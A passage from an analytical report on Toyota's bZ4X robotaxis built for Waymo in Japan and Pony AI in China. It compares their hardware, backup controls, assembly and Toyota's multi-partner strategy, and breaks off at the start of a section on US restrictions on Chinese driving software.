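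Pony AI's annual report called the Toyotas the "backbone" of its expansion in 2026. When the partners set the target of 1,000 bZ4Xs, Pony AI was aiming for just over 3,000 robotaxis in total, so the Toyotas would have made up about a third of them. By August, Pony AI had raised its overall target to more than 3,500, without a matching increase for the bZ4X. If the partners reach 1,000, the bZ4X will make up about 29% of a fleet of 3,500.

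The bZ4X target has also had less attention lately. In the November results, Leo Wang, Pony AI's chief financial officer, listed the company's goals for the year as 3,500 robotaxis, 20 cities and 3.5 times the robotaxi revenue of 2025. He did not include the target of 1,000 bZ4Xs. The omission may mean little, because the target partly belongs to the joint venture, but it could also mean that the partners expect to miss it.

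The plan to cover the tier-one cities is further behind. Monika reported that Pony AI and Toyota "now operate Robotaxi services" in all four, but this refers to the whole partnership, which had Lexus and Sienna taxis in those cities in 2023. Toyota's Chinese subsidiary has announced a public bZ4X service only in Nansha. The partners plan to test the car in other cities before launching there. Nansha alone is unlikely to need 1,000 of the cars.

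## How the two vehicles compare

Waymo and Pony AI start from the same base vehicle and add different sensors, computers and software. How similar the resulting taxis are depends mostly on whether Toyota uses one design for both companies' backup controls and for the link through which a driving system steers and brakes the car. If it does, Toyota has a platform it could offer to a third company. Otherwise, the two taxis share little more than a body, a battery and a name.

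Toyota has not said whether the two vehicles share a design. It seems somewhat more likely that they do, based more on Toyota's earlier robotaxis than on its announcements about the bZ4X.

### The car underneath

Both versions use the recently updated bZ4X. SelfDrivingCars360's *Pony.ai and GAC Toyota debut mass-produced robotaxi based on Toyota's bZ4X EV* lists the Pony AI car as 4.69 metres long, 1.86 metres wide and 1.65 metres high, the same as the ordinary model. The height probably leaves out any roof sensors. A single motor produces 163 kilowatts, and a four-wheel-drive version has two motors.

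Toyota has not published specifications for the Waymo version. Pappas reported that the ordinary car has a 74.7 kilowatt-hour battery and a range of 505 kilometres in the European test or 406 in the American one. A robotaxi would probably have a shorter range, because its sensors and computers use electricity even when the car is stopped. If they drew 1.5 kilowatts (an assumed figure), they would use 15 kilowatt-hours in ten hours of work, or a fifth of the battery's capacity.

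Waymo's sensors sit on the roof, both bumpers, the front fenders, the tailgate and the rear spoiler. The rest of the bodywork comes from the standard car, so Toyota can presumably use the same tools to press most of the panels for taxis and private cars.

### From a planned path to a turning wheel

A driving system has no need to turn a steering wheel or press a pedal. It exchanges messages with the car's own controllers in a continuous loop:

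1. The software plans a path and a speed for the next few seconds, for example to slow down behind a bus and stop three metres short of it.
2. It converts the first moment of that plan into commands, such as a steering angle and a rate of braking.
3. The car's controllers carry out the commands. To slow an electric car, they can run the motor as a generator, press the brake pads against the discs, or do both.
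4. The car reports its actual speed, its steering angle and any faults. If it is slowing less than planned, the software asks for more braking in the next round.
5. If a part fails, its duplicate takes over, and the driving system drops its plan in favour of one that ends in a safe stop.

Delays in this loop matter because a car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres every tenth of a second. The rule for which side has control also has to cover the car's own safety features. Many private cars brake automatically when a collision looks likely. If the car braked this way while the driving system was steering around an obstacle, the two together could be worse than either response alone. The carmaker has to disable such features in a robotaxi or put them under the driving system's control.

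### Losing the main brakes at 50 km/h

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road ahead of a robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h (13.89 metres per second), and the main brake circuit fails just as the driving system commands a hard stop.

Neither program has published braking figures, so this example uses the minimums in UN Regulation No. 13-H, an international rule for car brakes. The regulation requires a deceleration of at least 6.43 m/s² from working brakes and at least 2.44 m/s² from the secondary braking that remains after a failure. The example also assumes the car takes 0.3 seconds to detect the fault and switch to the backup.

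The braking distance is the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration:

- With working brakes, the car stops in 13.89² ÷ (2 × 6.43) = 15 metres.
- After the failure, it first rolls 13.89 × 0.3 = 4.2 metres before the backup acts. It then needs another 13.89² ÷ (2 × 2.44) = 39.5 metres, which makes about 44 metres in all.

The failure nearly triples the stopping distance. The car is still moving at about 43 km/h at the point where it would have stopped without the failure. A backup as strong as the main circuit would reduce the total to around 19 metres. An outsider therefore can't learn much from the fact that a robotaxi has backup brakes unless the maker also discloses how strong they are and how fast they take over.

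The fault report also matters because, when only the weak backup is left, it lets the driving system slow the car before it needs to stop. From 25 km/h, the same backup would stop the car in about 10 metres.

Two brake units that share a power cable can fail together, so the backup controls include power and communication as well as brakes. If the main driving computer fails, another must be able to brake and steer the car out of traffic. That spare computer is part of the driving system, so Toyota cannot provide it in the base vehicle.

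Pandaily, a news site that covers Chinese technology, reported that Pony AI's seventh-generation system has more than 20 redundant systems and makes over 1,000 monitoring checks. Those figures are for the BAIC and GAC taxis, which use the same generation of the system as the Toyota. They are also hard to interpret, because "redundant system" could mean a second set of brakes or a spare data cable.

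### Who designs the backup controls

Accounts differ on who designed the Pony AI car's backup systems. Monika wrote that the partners developed and validated the design jointly. According to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai Launches 7th-Gen bZ4X Robotaxi Pilot Operations in Guangzhou* (2026), Pony AI turned its experience into requirements for the vehicle, and Toyota contributed to the design of the backup architecture. Awan (2026), in *Pony.ai and Toyota begin mass production of bZ4X robotaxi*, credited the backup design to Toyota's Chinese subsidiary and GAC Toyota.

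These accounts are consistent if Pony AI specified what the car had to withstand, the Toyota companies designed the duplicate steering and brakes, and all of them tested the result. In that case, Pony AI influenced the base vehicle before its design was final.

There is no comparable account for Waymo. In a February post on its sixth-generation system, Waymo (2026) wrote that it works with carmakers to make sure base vehicles are "Waymo Driver ready". For a Level 4 taxi, readiness must include backup controls.

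GAC Toyota was already building a bZ4X with such controls by the time Toyota and Waymo named the model. Designing a second set from scratch would repeat slow and expensive work, so Toyota has a good reason to reuse at least the basic architecture. But Waymo may want stronger backup brakes or more electrical power than Pony AI does, and Toyota may buy the parts from different suppliers in Japan and China, so the two cars could share an architecture without having interchangeable parts.

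### Toyota's interface for outside driving systems

Toyota's standard way of connecting its vehicles to other companies' driving systems is older than either bZ4X program. When it presented its e-Palette shuttle concept in January 2018, Toyota said it would open its vehicle control interface to developers of automated driving. It later used the name Autono-MaaS, a blend of "autonomous" and "mobility as a service", for vehicles designed to take such systems, including a version of the Sienna minivan.

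Toyota's patent applications from the early 2020s divide the robotaxi into a vehicle platform, which Toyota makes, and a driving kit, which another company adds. A "vehicle control interface box" translates messages in both directions between the two. The applications describe designs with two of these boxes, so that the link has a backup.

The driving kit sends a small set of commands through the box to request a direction of travel, an acceleration, a front-wheel angle, or that the car stay immobilised. The platform sends back its measured speed, its wheel angle, and whether it is under manual or automated control.

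The acceleration command shows how Toyota benefits from this arrangement. The kit specifies a rate of slowing, and Toyota's own controllers divide the work between the motor and the brakes. The outside company doesn't need to know how a particular model's brakes work, so Toyota can keep those details private and change the brakes without asking the company to rewrite its software. The same feature could in principle hurt Toyota, since a driving system that needs only a few simple commands should be easier to move to another carmaker's vehicle.

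No public source confirms that either bZ4X uses this interface. The circumstantial evidence that Pony AI's does is fairly good, because its previous generation of robotaxis used the Autono-MaaS version of the Sienna. Pony AI's software has therefore already controlled a Toyota through Toyota's own interface, and both companies would have had to start again to use a different one.

The case is weaker for Waymo. The phrase "Waymo Driver ready" suggests that Waymo brings its own list of requirements to each carmaker, and it has worked with enough Jaguar, Zeekr and Hyundai vehicles to know what it needs. Toyota might have adapted its interface to those requirements, or Waymo might have written a translation layer for Toyota's interface. The best evidence that Toyota has one robotaxi platform would be a single published specification for both cars, which Toyota has not released.

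### Sensors

Toyota did not say in its October announcement which generation of the Waymo Driver the bZ4X will carry. The best available evidence is a secondhand account by 今泉, who wrote that the trade newspaper Nikkan Jidosha Shimbun had reported the sixth generation on the day of the announcement. That is plausible, because the sixth is Waymo's current system and Waymo designed it to fit several kinds of vehicle. The Jaguars Waymo has been testing in Tokyo carry the fifth, so if the newspaper was right, Waymo will have to validate new sensors in Japan as well as a new car. It should still be able to reuse its maps and much of what it has learned about Tokyo traffic.

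In 2024 Waymo said its basic sixth-generation sensor set had 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and several microphones to pick up sirens, and could detect objects up to 500 metres away. In a February 2026 post, Waymo did not repeat these totals but said the system has less than half as many cameras as the fifth generation, which is consistent with 13 because the fifth had 29.

The cameras now use 17-megapixel image sensors. Each captures about as many pixels as two ordinary 8-megapixel car cameras, so Waymo can cover the same view with fewer cameras. Short-range lidars measure distances close to the car, where a few centimetres matter next to a cyclist or an opening door. They also compensate when dirt or glare obscures the cameras' view. Waymo rearranges the sensors for each vehicle model, so the bZ4X could have a different number.

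Pony AI's seventh-generation sensor suite has 34 sensors of six types, according to Pandaily, including 14 cameras, 9 lidars, 4 radars and 7 sensors of types that Pandaily does not name. The suite's claimed range is 650 metres.

Pandaily was again describing the BAIC and GAC taxis. ClubAlfa's *Toyota's robotaxi gamble* gives the same numbers for the bZ4X, but ClubAlfa is a car-enthusiast site and may have assumed that all three models match. They probably do, at least roughly, since Pony AI presents them as one generation.

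The clearest difference is that Pony AI's car has more than twice as many lidars. This does not show that it perceives more, because a single spinning lidar on the roof can look in every direction, while a cheaper fixed unit covers only part of the view. A company can reasonably buy a few expensive lidars or many cheap ones. The headline detection ranges are not comparable either, because neither company gives the size of the object or the weather with its figure, and a system can detect a lorry on a clear day from much further away than a child in dark clothes at night.

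### Computers and costs

Pony AI has disclosed more about its computer than Waymo has. AAP's *Pony.ai Announces New Generation Autonomous Driving Compute Platform*, a company release, says that the seventh-generation robotaxis use a controller with four NVIDIA Orin chips, each of which combines several kinds of processor. Waymo says that it has moved more of the processing onto chips it designs itself, but it has not named the main computer that a bZ4X would use.

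The same AAP release announced a successor to Pony AI's computer, built on a newer NVIDIA platform. Pony AI's sixth-generation computer dates from 2022 and its seventh from 2025. If that pace continues, two or three newer generations could come out during the life of a taxi designed to last ten years. Replacing the computer would be much simpler if the link to the car stayed the same, so both Pony AI and Toyota have a reason to want a stable interface.

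Pony AI claims that its driving kit costs 70% less than the previous generation. Just Auto specified that this refers to the bill of materials, meaning what Pony AI pays for parts. The figure excludes the base vehicle, installation labour and software development. The lower cost doesn't necessarily mean the parts are less durable, because all the core parts are "automotive-grade", a label for components that can withstand years of heat, cold and vibration in a car.

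Waymo says only that its sixth-generation system costs less than its fifth. It attributes the saving partly to using fewer cameras and partly to falling lidar and radar prices across the car industry. Pony AI must have benefited from the same falling prices, so its own engineering doesn't account for all of its 70% cost reduction. Without a starting price for either system, outsiders can't tell which is cheaper, even after Pony AI's reduction.

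### Assembly at Takaoka and in Guangzhou

Factory integration is a new method for Waymo, which completes the Ojai at what Waymo (2026) calls its "driver integration plant" in Mesa, Arizona.

GAC Toyota and Pony AI share the work on the dedicated line in Guangzhou, though Pony AI did not specify in its February release, carried by the news agency AAP, which company does which tasks. Toyota has said that it will install the hardware itself at Takaoka, and it has not mentioned any Waymo staff on the factory floor. Waymo's engineers will surely help set up and check the process, but Toyota seems to have more of the formal responsibility there than it does in China.

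Takaoka also makes electric cars for private buyers. According to *A Workplace for All* (2025), in the company's own publication Toyota Times, Toyota converted one of the plant's two assembly lines in August 2025 into its first line in Japan dedicated to battery-electric cars. The new bZ4X was still the only model built on it that December. Toyota has not said whether workers will fit Waymo's hardware on that line or elsewhere in the building, and its phrase "under one roof" could mean either.

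On a moving line, each station has a fixed amount of time for each car, so a taxi that needs an extra hour of sensor checks would hold up the private cars behind it. Using a separate area avoids the delay but makes the process more like an ordinary conversion done next door.

Takaoka's advantage is flexibility, because Toyota can keep the base-vehicle line busy with private bZ4Xs if Waymo orders only a few dozen taxis in 2027. The Guangzhou line avoids conflicts with other models but depends on steady orders. Producing 1,000 robotaxis over 250 working days comes to four a day, which is very little for a car factory. If the line makes nothing else, each taxi bears a large share of the line's fixed costs.

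The table compares the hardware and assembly of the two versions. The sensor figures come from general descriptions of each driving system, and neither company has confirmed them for the bZ4X.

| | Waymo version | Pony AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Sixth generation, according to one newspaper | Seventh generation |
| Cameras | 13 | 14 |
| Lidars | 4 | 9 |
| Radars | 6 | 4 |
| Total sensors | Unknown | 34 |
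| Main computer | Unknown | Four NVIDIA Orin chips |
| Cost of driving hardware | Unknown, but lower than the fifth generation | Unknown, but parts cost 70% less than in the sixth generation |
| Control interface | Unknown | Unknown |
| Design of backup controls | Unknown | Toyota companies, to Pony AI's requirements |
| Installation of driving system | By Toyota at Takaoka, exact place unknown | By GAC Toyota and Pony AI on a dedicated line |

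### Inside the cabin

Passengers will notice differences between the two cabins. Toyota is giving the Waymo version automatic doors, a powered tailgate and ambient lighting. Automatic doors matter in a driverless taxi because if a passenger leaves an ordinary door open, nobody is in the car to close it, and the taxi is stuck until someone does. A powered tailgate deals with the same problem when passengers load or unload luggage. Both features should also help passengers who have trouble with heavy doors, which Toyota gives as one purpose of the design.

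Pony AI's published features are mostly electronic, including Bluetooth unlocking, app-controlled air conditioning, a voice assistant and online music. Monika also reported that the company had refined how the car accelerates, brakes and corners to make the ride smoother. This depends mainly on software, so Pony AI can keep improving it after the car leaves the factory. Pandaily mentions a physical emergency button in the sister models, which the Toyota may also have.

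Neither Pony AI nor Toyota lists automatic doors for the Chinese car. If it lacks them, the doors are the clearest known difference in the part of the taxi that Toyota builds. Automatic doors require motors, extra wiring, and sensors that detect a trapped hand, all of which Toyota has to design and test. Toyota would therefore be doing at least some vehicle engineering for Waymo that it did not do for Pony AI, even if the two cars have the same brakes and steering.

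## The case that Toyota is choosing to supply many driving companies

Nobody knows which driving system will succeed. Waymo, Pony AI and their competitors use different sensors and software, and any of them could fail for reasons unrelated to the car, such as a serious crash, a ban or a lack of money. They all need cars with strong brakes, durable batteries and a steady supply of spare parts. If Toyota builds for several of them, it can sell cars whichever of them succeeds, and it learns how its cars wear when used as taxis day and night.

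Driving companies need carmakers too. Waymo's chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, said in March 2026 that the company focuses on the driving system, not on making cars. The Autonomy Economy commented that even the best driving system is only a "research project" without a vehicle. A carmaker that can build thousands of taxis with backup controls therefore has a scarce product and little reason to supply only one customer.

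Supplying several driving companies lowers Toyota's risk of having a factory without orders, but does not by itself increase its average sales. Suppose three companies are equally likely to win a market for 90,000 taxis a year, and the two losers close. If Toyota builds all of one company's cars and none of the others', it has a one-in-three chance of selling 90,000 a year, which averages 30,000. If it builds a third of each company's cars, it sells 30,000 whichever company wins.

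To sell more on average, Toyota would have to win more than a third of each company's orders without promising exclusivity. If it won half, it would sell 45,000 cars a year. The case for supplying many companies therefore depends on Toyota's cars being good enough that driving companies want them even though rivals can buy them too.

Robotaxi sales are still too small to be Toyota's reason for supplying driving companies. Toyota sells more than ten million cars a year, so the 1,000 bZ4Xs planned for China amount to less than an hour of its average output. For now, it gains experience and a position in a market that may become much larger.

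### What Toyota's executives have said

Hiroki Nakajima, Toyota's executive vice president, came closest to this reasoning when Toyota and Waymo announced the bZ4X plan in October 2026. He said safety technology makes the biggest difference "when it reaches as many people as possible". He was talking only about Waymo's system, but his point is also a reason to build cars for every good driving system.

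Nakajima also said that "No single company can achieve the goal of zero traffic accidents alone". In the sentence before, he was discussing how to connect vehicles with traffic infrastructure, so he probably meant that Toyota needs cities and road authorities as well as companies like Waymo, not that it has a policy of working with many driving companies. He made a related point at an event reported by the Toyota Mobility Foundation, where he said that vehicles alone are physically unable to prevent certain accidents, including some that involve pedestrians. A car's sensors cannot detect someone behind a parked lorry, for example, but a roadside sensor might.

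Toyota described its partners more generally in *Responses to inquiries from shareholders posted on the dedicated website* (Toyota, 2026), published around its annual meeting in June. Replying to a shareholder who had asked for highly automated cars for elderly people, Toyota said it was developing automated driving and bringing it into use "together with various partners". Most of the answer was about vehicle software, safety and Toyota's aim of ending traffic accidents. Toyota did not mention taxis or explain how it chooses partners.

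At the meeting, a shareholder asked whether Toyota was trying to do too much. Kenta Kon, who had become president in April and had previously worked at Woven by Toyota, replied by discussing Toyota's aim of becoming a "mobility company". He said "at this point I still don't have an answer" about what that term means, according to Toyota Times' *Determined to Take Responsibility* (2026). His reply makes it harder to believe that Toyota is carrying out a detailed master plan, but it fits a more modest version of the view, because a company that doesn't know how its industry will develop has a good reason to work with several partners.

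The clearest statements of the policy come from journalists. *Toyota backs Tier IV in level 4 autonomous vehicle push* (Vimal, 2026) summarised a Nikkei Asia report that Toyota follows a "multi-pathway" philosophy of choosing technologies and alliances to suit each market. Toyota uses the same term for its policy of selling hybrid, battery-electric and hydrogen cars. Gasgoo's *1% Stake, 100% Strategy* attributed to Toyota a "core" belief that no single company can solve automated driving for every region, but did not quote anyone at Toyota. Nakajima later made a similar remark, but he was talking about accidents.

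Both articles describe Toyota as choosing local partners in each region, which is a narrower policy than supplying many driving companies. In June 2026 Vimal wrote that Toyota was concentrating on buses and similar vehicles in Japan while working with robotaxi developers in the United States and China. Four months later, Toyota and Waymo chose Japan for their first robotaxis, so Toyota's partners are no longer clearly divided by region, and may never have been.

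### Toyota's record with other partners

Toyota has made three types of deal with companies that work on automated driving: it supplies vehicles to them, buys shares in them, and buys driver-assistance systems from them. These are easy to confuse, and a Toyota white paper on automated driving covers the company's "Programs, Partnerships, and Investments" in a single chapter (Toyota, 2020). Only supplying vehicles directly supports the view that Toyota wants to build cars for many driving companies. Shares give Toyota part of a company's profits but don't necessarily give Toyota's factories any work, and in driver-assistance contracts Toyota is the customer.

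The table covers the main partners apart from Waymo and Pony AI.

| Partner | Type of deal | Date | Money or vehicle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving unit | Vehicle supply and shares | 2018–2019 | Sienna minivans; $667 million from Toyota and Denso | Uber sold the unit to Aurora in January 2021 |
| Aurora | Vehicle supply; shares through the Uber unit | February 2021 | Sienna minivans | Aurora tested the minivans, then concentrated on trucks |
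| May Mobility | Vehicle supply and shares | From December 2019 | Sienna and e-Palette; Toyota led a $50 million funding round | Sienna in commercial service; e-Palette due on Japanese public roads in 2026 |
| Didi | Shares and a joint venture | July 2019 | $600 million | Didi chose a GAC car for its robotaxi |
| Momenta | Shares and driver assistance | 2020–2021 | Part of a $500 million funding round | Momenta supplies driver assistance for Toyota's bZ3X in China |
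| Nvidia | Driver assistance | January 2025 | Computer chips and operating system | Toyota plans to use them in its next generation of cars |
| Tier IV | Shares and automated driving for a Toyota vehicle | June 2026 | About 1 billion yen; e-Palette | Level 4 version planned for fiscal 2027 |

### The Sienna

The best evidence that Toyota is choosing to supply many driving companies is the Sienna minivan. Toyota developed a version for outside driving systems and provided it to Uber, Aurora, May Mobility and Pony AI. The Sienna is a hybrid with sliding doors, which suit passengers getting out beside traffic.

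Toyota first worked with Uber, investing $500 million in the ride-hailing company in August 2018 and agreeing to fit Uber's driving system to Siennas. The cars were due to start carrying passengers on a small scale in 2021, but Uber decided to sell its self-driving unit before they did. The buyer, Aurora, an American developer of automated driving, then made its own agreement with Toyota and Denso, Toyota's largest parts supplier. Aurora fitted its system to Siennas and tested them, but it gave priority to its trucks, which started driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025. Toyota had tried much the same plan with both companies, and neither attempt had led to a taxi service.

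The Sienna did better with May Mobility, a Michigan company that runs small automated transport services, often for towns and transit agencies. May Mobility was using the minivan in commercial service by April 2025, according to Automotive News' *Toyota and Waymo tie-up could reshape the self-driving tech landscape* (2025). Later that year, passengers in Atlanta could book one through the ride-hailing app Lyft.

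Toyota led May Mobility's funding round in December 2019 while still working with Uber's self-driving unit. Both companies were American, so a conflict between China and the United States can't explain why Toyota worked with both instead of choosing one. This overlap supports the idea of deliberate choice better than anything in the two bZ4X programs does.

Pony AI and Toyota had only about 200 converted Siennas and Lexuses in China by August 2023. Toyota had shown that several companies could use one of its vehicles, but not that supplying them could become a sizeable business.

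### The e-Palette

Toyota is now taking the same approach in Japan with the e-Palette, an electric shuttle that can also serve as a mobile shop. When it went on sale in September 2025, it needed a human driver. Toyota planned trials with "automated driving partners", dealers and local authorities, and aimed to introduce a Level 4 version in fiscal 2027, which in Japan usually starts in April 2027.

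May Mobility is one of these partners. May Mobility and NTT Mobility, part of the Japanese telecoms group NTT, planned to put Toyota's autonomous e-Palette shuttle on public roads in 2026. This would be the first time an autonomous e-Palette ran on public roads in Japan, according to MarkLines' *May Mobility, NTT Mobility to launch rides on Toyota’s autonomous e-Palette*.

Tier IV, a Japanese company that builds driving systems on the open-source software Autoware, joined in June 2026. Toyota bought 1% of Tier IV and signed a memorandum of understanding under which it intends to put the company's technology in the e-Palette. Vimal linked the investment to the Japanese government's target of Level 4 services in 100 places by fiscal 2027. The target could create demand for shuttles in many towns, though probably only a few in each.

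If these plans succeed, Toyota vehicles in Japan will use three outside driving systems, from May Mobility, Tier IV and Waymo. All three companies are free to work there, so national restrictions don't explain why Toyota uses different partners. Toyota could still be choosing each one for a particular job, such as Tier IV for a shuttle on a fixed route and Waymo for a taxi that can go anywhere in its service area. That would differ somewhat from hedging between competitors, because Tier IV's success in shuttles would not protect Toyota if Waymo failed in taxis.

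The Tier IV deal also differs from the Waymo deal in who buys from whom. Waymo will use Toyota's cars in its own ride-hailing service, whereas Tier IV is to provide technology for Toyota's shuttle, which Toyota could sell as a complete vehicle to a bus company or a town. The Tier IV deal is therefore good evidence that Toyota is willing to use many driving systems, but weaker evidence that it wants to sell vehicles to many driving companies.

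In an undated presentation on a Japanese Cabinet Office website, Toyota described what an automated transport service would need besides the vehicle and its driving system, including an operations centre and a data platform called the Mobility Service Platform. Service companies would inspect the system every day and collect broken-down vehicles. Toyota has not announced a role for the data platform in either bZ4X program, and supplying only the car is a smaller role than it once envisioned.

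### Shares and driver-assistance contracts

Toyota spent far more on shares than on any known vehicle program of that period. Between 2018 and 2020, it invested $500 million in Uber, $600 million in the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi and $400 million in Pony AI. That comes to $1.5 billion, not counting its part of the $667 million it and Denso invested in Uber's self-driving unit.

The results for Toyota's factories were mixed. Pony AI chose a Toyota for its robotaxi, but Didi did not, even though Toyota had invested $600 million in the company. Didi developed its robotaxi with Aion, the electric-car brand of GAC, Toyota's own joint-venture partner. Toyota's investment deal with Didi also included a joint venture with GAC Toyota, but this was to provide services for Didi's human drivers.

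Toyota's latest investment, a stake in Tier IV, cost an estimated 1 billion yen ($6.2 million), about a sixty-fifth of what it put into Pony AI. The money came from Toyota Invention Partners, a subsidiary that Toyota set up with 100 billion yen in September 2025 to encourage collaboration with outside companies, according to Woven by Toyota's *Toyota Launches Strategic Investment Subsidiary and Woven Capital Fund II* (2025). Toyota has not announced any investment in Waymo.

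Toyota seems to have moved from buying large stakes in driving companies to building vehicles for them. If so, its policy of supplying many companies is newer than its partnerships since 2018 would suggest, and the bZ4X is the first serious test of that policy.

The contracts with Momenta and Nvidia cover private cars. Momenta, a Chinese software company, supplies driver assistance for the bZ3X, an electric car that GAC Toyota sells to Chinese families. Nvidia provides chips and an operating system for cars that Toyota will sell under its own name. Toyota evidently likes to have several suppliers, as most carmakers do, but that doesn't show that it wants to supply taxis to many driving companies. Adding these contracts to the list makes the robotaxi policy look more established than it is.

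### Whether the failures count against the policy

Toyota's record of supplying driving companies is arguably poor. The Uber plan ended before the service began, Aurora turned to trucks, Didi bought from another carmaker, and May Mobility is still small. Only Pony AI is known to have reached mass production with a Toyota.

The reply is that a carmaker with several partners should expect some failures. Augustin Wegscheider of Boston Consulting Group told Automotive News that it was "smart" for carmakers to have several partnerships at once, especially in different regions. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, said in the same article that no one had yet found a robotaxi business model that worked. If that was right in April 2025, Toyota would have been unwise to commit to only one company.

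This reply is reasonable, but it would fit almost any record. If a success shows that Toyota chose well and a failure shows that it was right to hedge, the list of partners can't count against the view. The terms of Toyota's contracts would be a better test. For example, a promise to build robotaxis only for Waymo outside China would be strong evidence against a policy of supplying many companies. Toyota and Waymo have not disclosed whether their agreement contains a term like this.

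Toyota's practice of giving new partners a vehicle it has already developed also supports the view fairly well that it is choosing to supply many driving companies. It did this with the Sienna and appears to be doing it with the e-Palette and the bZ4X. A carmaker that merely accepted whatever deals came along would be more likely to end up with a different vehicle for each.

### The cost of doing the work twice

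Each driving company needs its own sensor mounts, wiring, cooling, factory checks and safety tests. Toyota has not published what this costs, but suppose adapting a car model for one company costs $50 million. That would add $1,000 to each car in an order of 50,000, or $50,000 to each car in an order of 1,000. If Waymo ordered 100 cars, the adaptation would cost $500,000 a car, more than any taxi could plausibly earn back.

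At today's volumes, an exclusive partnership would be cheaper because Toyota would pay for one adaptation instead of two. Supplying both Waymo and Pony AI makes financial sense only if Toyota expects at least one of them to place much larger orders, or if the two companies pay for the engineering.

A common design would reduce the problem. If $30 million of the $50 million paid for backup controls and a control interface that both companies could use, the second adaptation would cost $20 million, and a third partner would cost less to add than the first. That would strengthen the case for many partners, since each new one would reuse work Toyota had already done. But Toyota has not confirmed that the two bZ4Xs share these parts, and differences such as the Waymo version's automatic doors reduce the saving.

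The extra work may also help Toyota improve its cars, because two driving companies can find different faults in the same base vehicle. If Pony AI's taxis wear out a door hinge after 100,000 kilometres, Toyota can strengthen the hinge on later cars, including private ones. It could learn about the wear without seeing any of Pony AI's software.

### What partners may fear

A driving company has to share a lot of information with its carmaker. Toyota needs to know where Waymo's sensors go, how much electricity its computers use, how hot they get and how technicians can check that they work. It will also learn how many cars Waymo wants and when, perhaps long before Waymo's competitors do. Meanwhile, Toyota builds cars with Pony AI, owns part of Tier IV and has its own software subsidiary.

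Waymo and Pony AI could reasonably worry that Toyota will use what it learns from one to help the other. Their software is probably safe, because Toyota does not need it to build the car. Costs, failure rates and production plans are harder to protect, since the same managers may eventually approve budgets for both programs.

Parts suppliers such as Bosch and Denso routinely deal with this problem. They sell to competing carmakers, so they use separate teams and sign contracts that restrict what each team can share. Toyota's two programs also have factories in separate countries, which should help. More importantly, Waymo agreed to the bZ4X plan almost nine months after Pony AI announced its own mass-produced version. Waymo must have known about its competitor's car and evidently judged the risk acceptable.

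One attraction of having many partners is that Toyota learns from all of them, but strict confidentiality limits how much of that knowledge it can use. It should be free to apply what it discovers about its own seats, brakes and batteries, but probably not what it learns about running a driving system. That knowledge may be more valuable if software earns most of the money in this business.

### Hyundai's open policy

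Hyundai openly does much the same thing. In August 2024, it announced an autonomous-vehicle "foundry" business, which would sell cars ready for Level 4 driving systems to companies around the world. The name comes from the chip industry, where foundries make chips that other companies design. Waymo became the first customer that October, and Herger lists Hyundai's electric Ioniq 5 among the vehicles in Waymo's programs.

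Hyundai also supplies the Ioniq 5 to Avride, an American robotaxi developer, and to Motional, which has been about 85% Hyundai-owned since 2024. This is a clearer example of the policy than Toyota's, because all three driving companies that use the Ioniq 5 compete in the United States.

The comparison makes the claim about Toyota more believable. A large carmaker evidently considers supplying many driving companies a business worth announcing. Waymo is also willing to buy from a carmaker that owns one of its competitors, Motional, so it can presumably accept Toyota's work with Pony AI.

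Hyundai's experience also suggests a less flattering motive. Motional paused its commercial services and cut many jobs in 2024, the same year Hyundai announced the foundry. Hyundai may have found selling cars to outsiders more attractive because building a driving system in-house was slow and expensive. Toyota could have chosen to supply many companies for similar reasons, in which case its partnerships would be more a sensible response to disappointment than an original plan.

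### One policy or two separate programs

Toyota does not appear to have described its bZ4X work with Waymo and Pony AI as a single policy. Its October announcement with Waymo did not mention Pony AI, although the Chinese service was to open 17 days later. The closest it came was its statement to shareholders about "various partners", which named no companies. Vimal and Gasgoo present the two programs together, but they were interpreting Toyota's actions.

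Toyota's silence is fairly weak evidence against such a policy. Waymo probably wouldn't want its launch announcement to advertise a competitor, and Toyota may have political reasons to keep the two programs apart in public. Hyundai could announce its foundry more easily because its main customers were not on opposite sides of the US-China rivalry.

The two programs also began in different parts of the Toyota group. Toyota's Chinese subsidiary and GAC Toyota signed the joint-venture agreement with Pony AI in 2023, while Toyota Motor Corporation in Japan made the agreement with Waymo. They may each have chosen the bZ4X just because it was the most suitable electric car a nearby factory could build. Headquarters must have approved both deals, but it could have done so because each made sense locally, without planning a global business around them.

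Judging by the Sienna and the e-Palette, deliberate choice is still a good explanation for why Toyota works with several driving companies, sometimes in the same country. It explains less well why the two largest programs are divided between an American company outside China and a Chinese company inside it. Toyota has not announced plans to offer Pony AI's bZ4X in Japan or Waymo's in China, which a carmaker might do if it were free to let the two systems compete everywhere.

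## The case that law and politics require separate programs

The simplest explanation for the divide between China and everywhere else is that governments leave Toyota no alternative. The argument has three steps:

1. Toyota wants to sell robotaxis both in China and outside it.
2. No driving system can readily get permission in both.
3. Toyota therefore needs at least two driving systems.

The first step of the argument is reasonably well supported. Toyota sells more than a million cars a year in China and more than two million in the United States, and it is preparing or running robotaxi production in both China and Japan.

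The second step depends on what "outside China" means. American law shuts out Chinese driving systems almost completely. Japan and Britain have no such ban, and Pony AI already carries passengers in Croatia. If Toyota wanted to sell only in countries like these, it could in principle use one system.

### The American ban on Chinese driving software

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on "connected vehicles", which include nearly all new cars because they exchange data wirelessly with other devices. The rule, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), bans some software and hardware from companies linked to China or Russia. The bureau reasoned that both governments can compel companies to help their security services, which could then collect data on Americans or control their cars remotely.

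The bureau first considered regulating six systems in the car, including battery management and driver assistance. Many commenters wanted a narrower rule, and the bureau kept two of the systems.

The rule covers only the software of automated driving systems, which it defines as systems that can do all of the driving, even if only in a limited area. This definition includes Waymo's and Pony AI's systems but not ordinary driver assistance. The rule also covers both the software and hardware of connectivity systems, which link the car to mobile networks, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. It exempts lidar, radar and cameras, so an American robotaxi can still carry a Chinese lidar.

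The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. The bans are based more on who made or supplied the parts than on where the car was built. Waymo's Ojai, which has a Chinese-built body, depends on that distinction.

Under the rule, a company counts as Chinese if it has its headquarters, main place of business or legal registration in China, or if Chinese owners control it. Pony AI meets this definition by its main place of business alone. The rule also exempts software from before 17 March 2026, as long as no Chinese company maintains or changes it afterwards. This exemption is little use for a driving system, because its developer has to keep updating it.

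### A Guangzhou bZ4X in Phoenix

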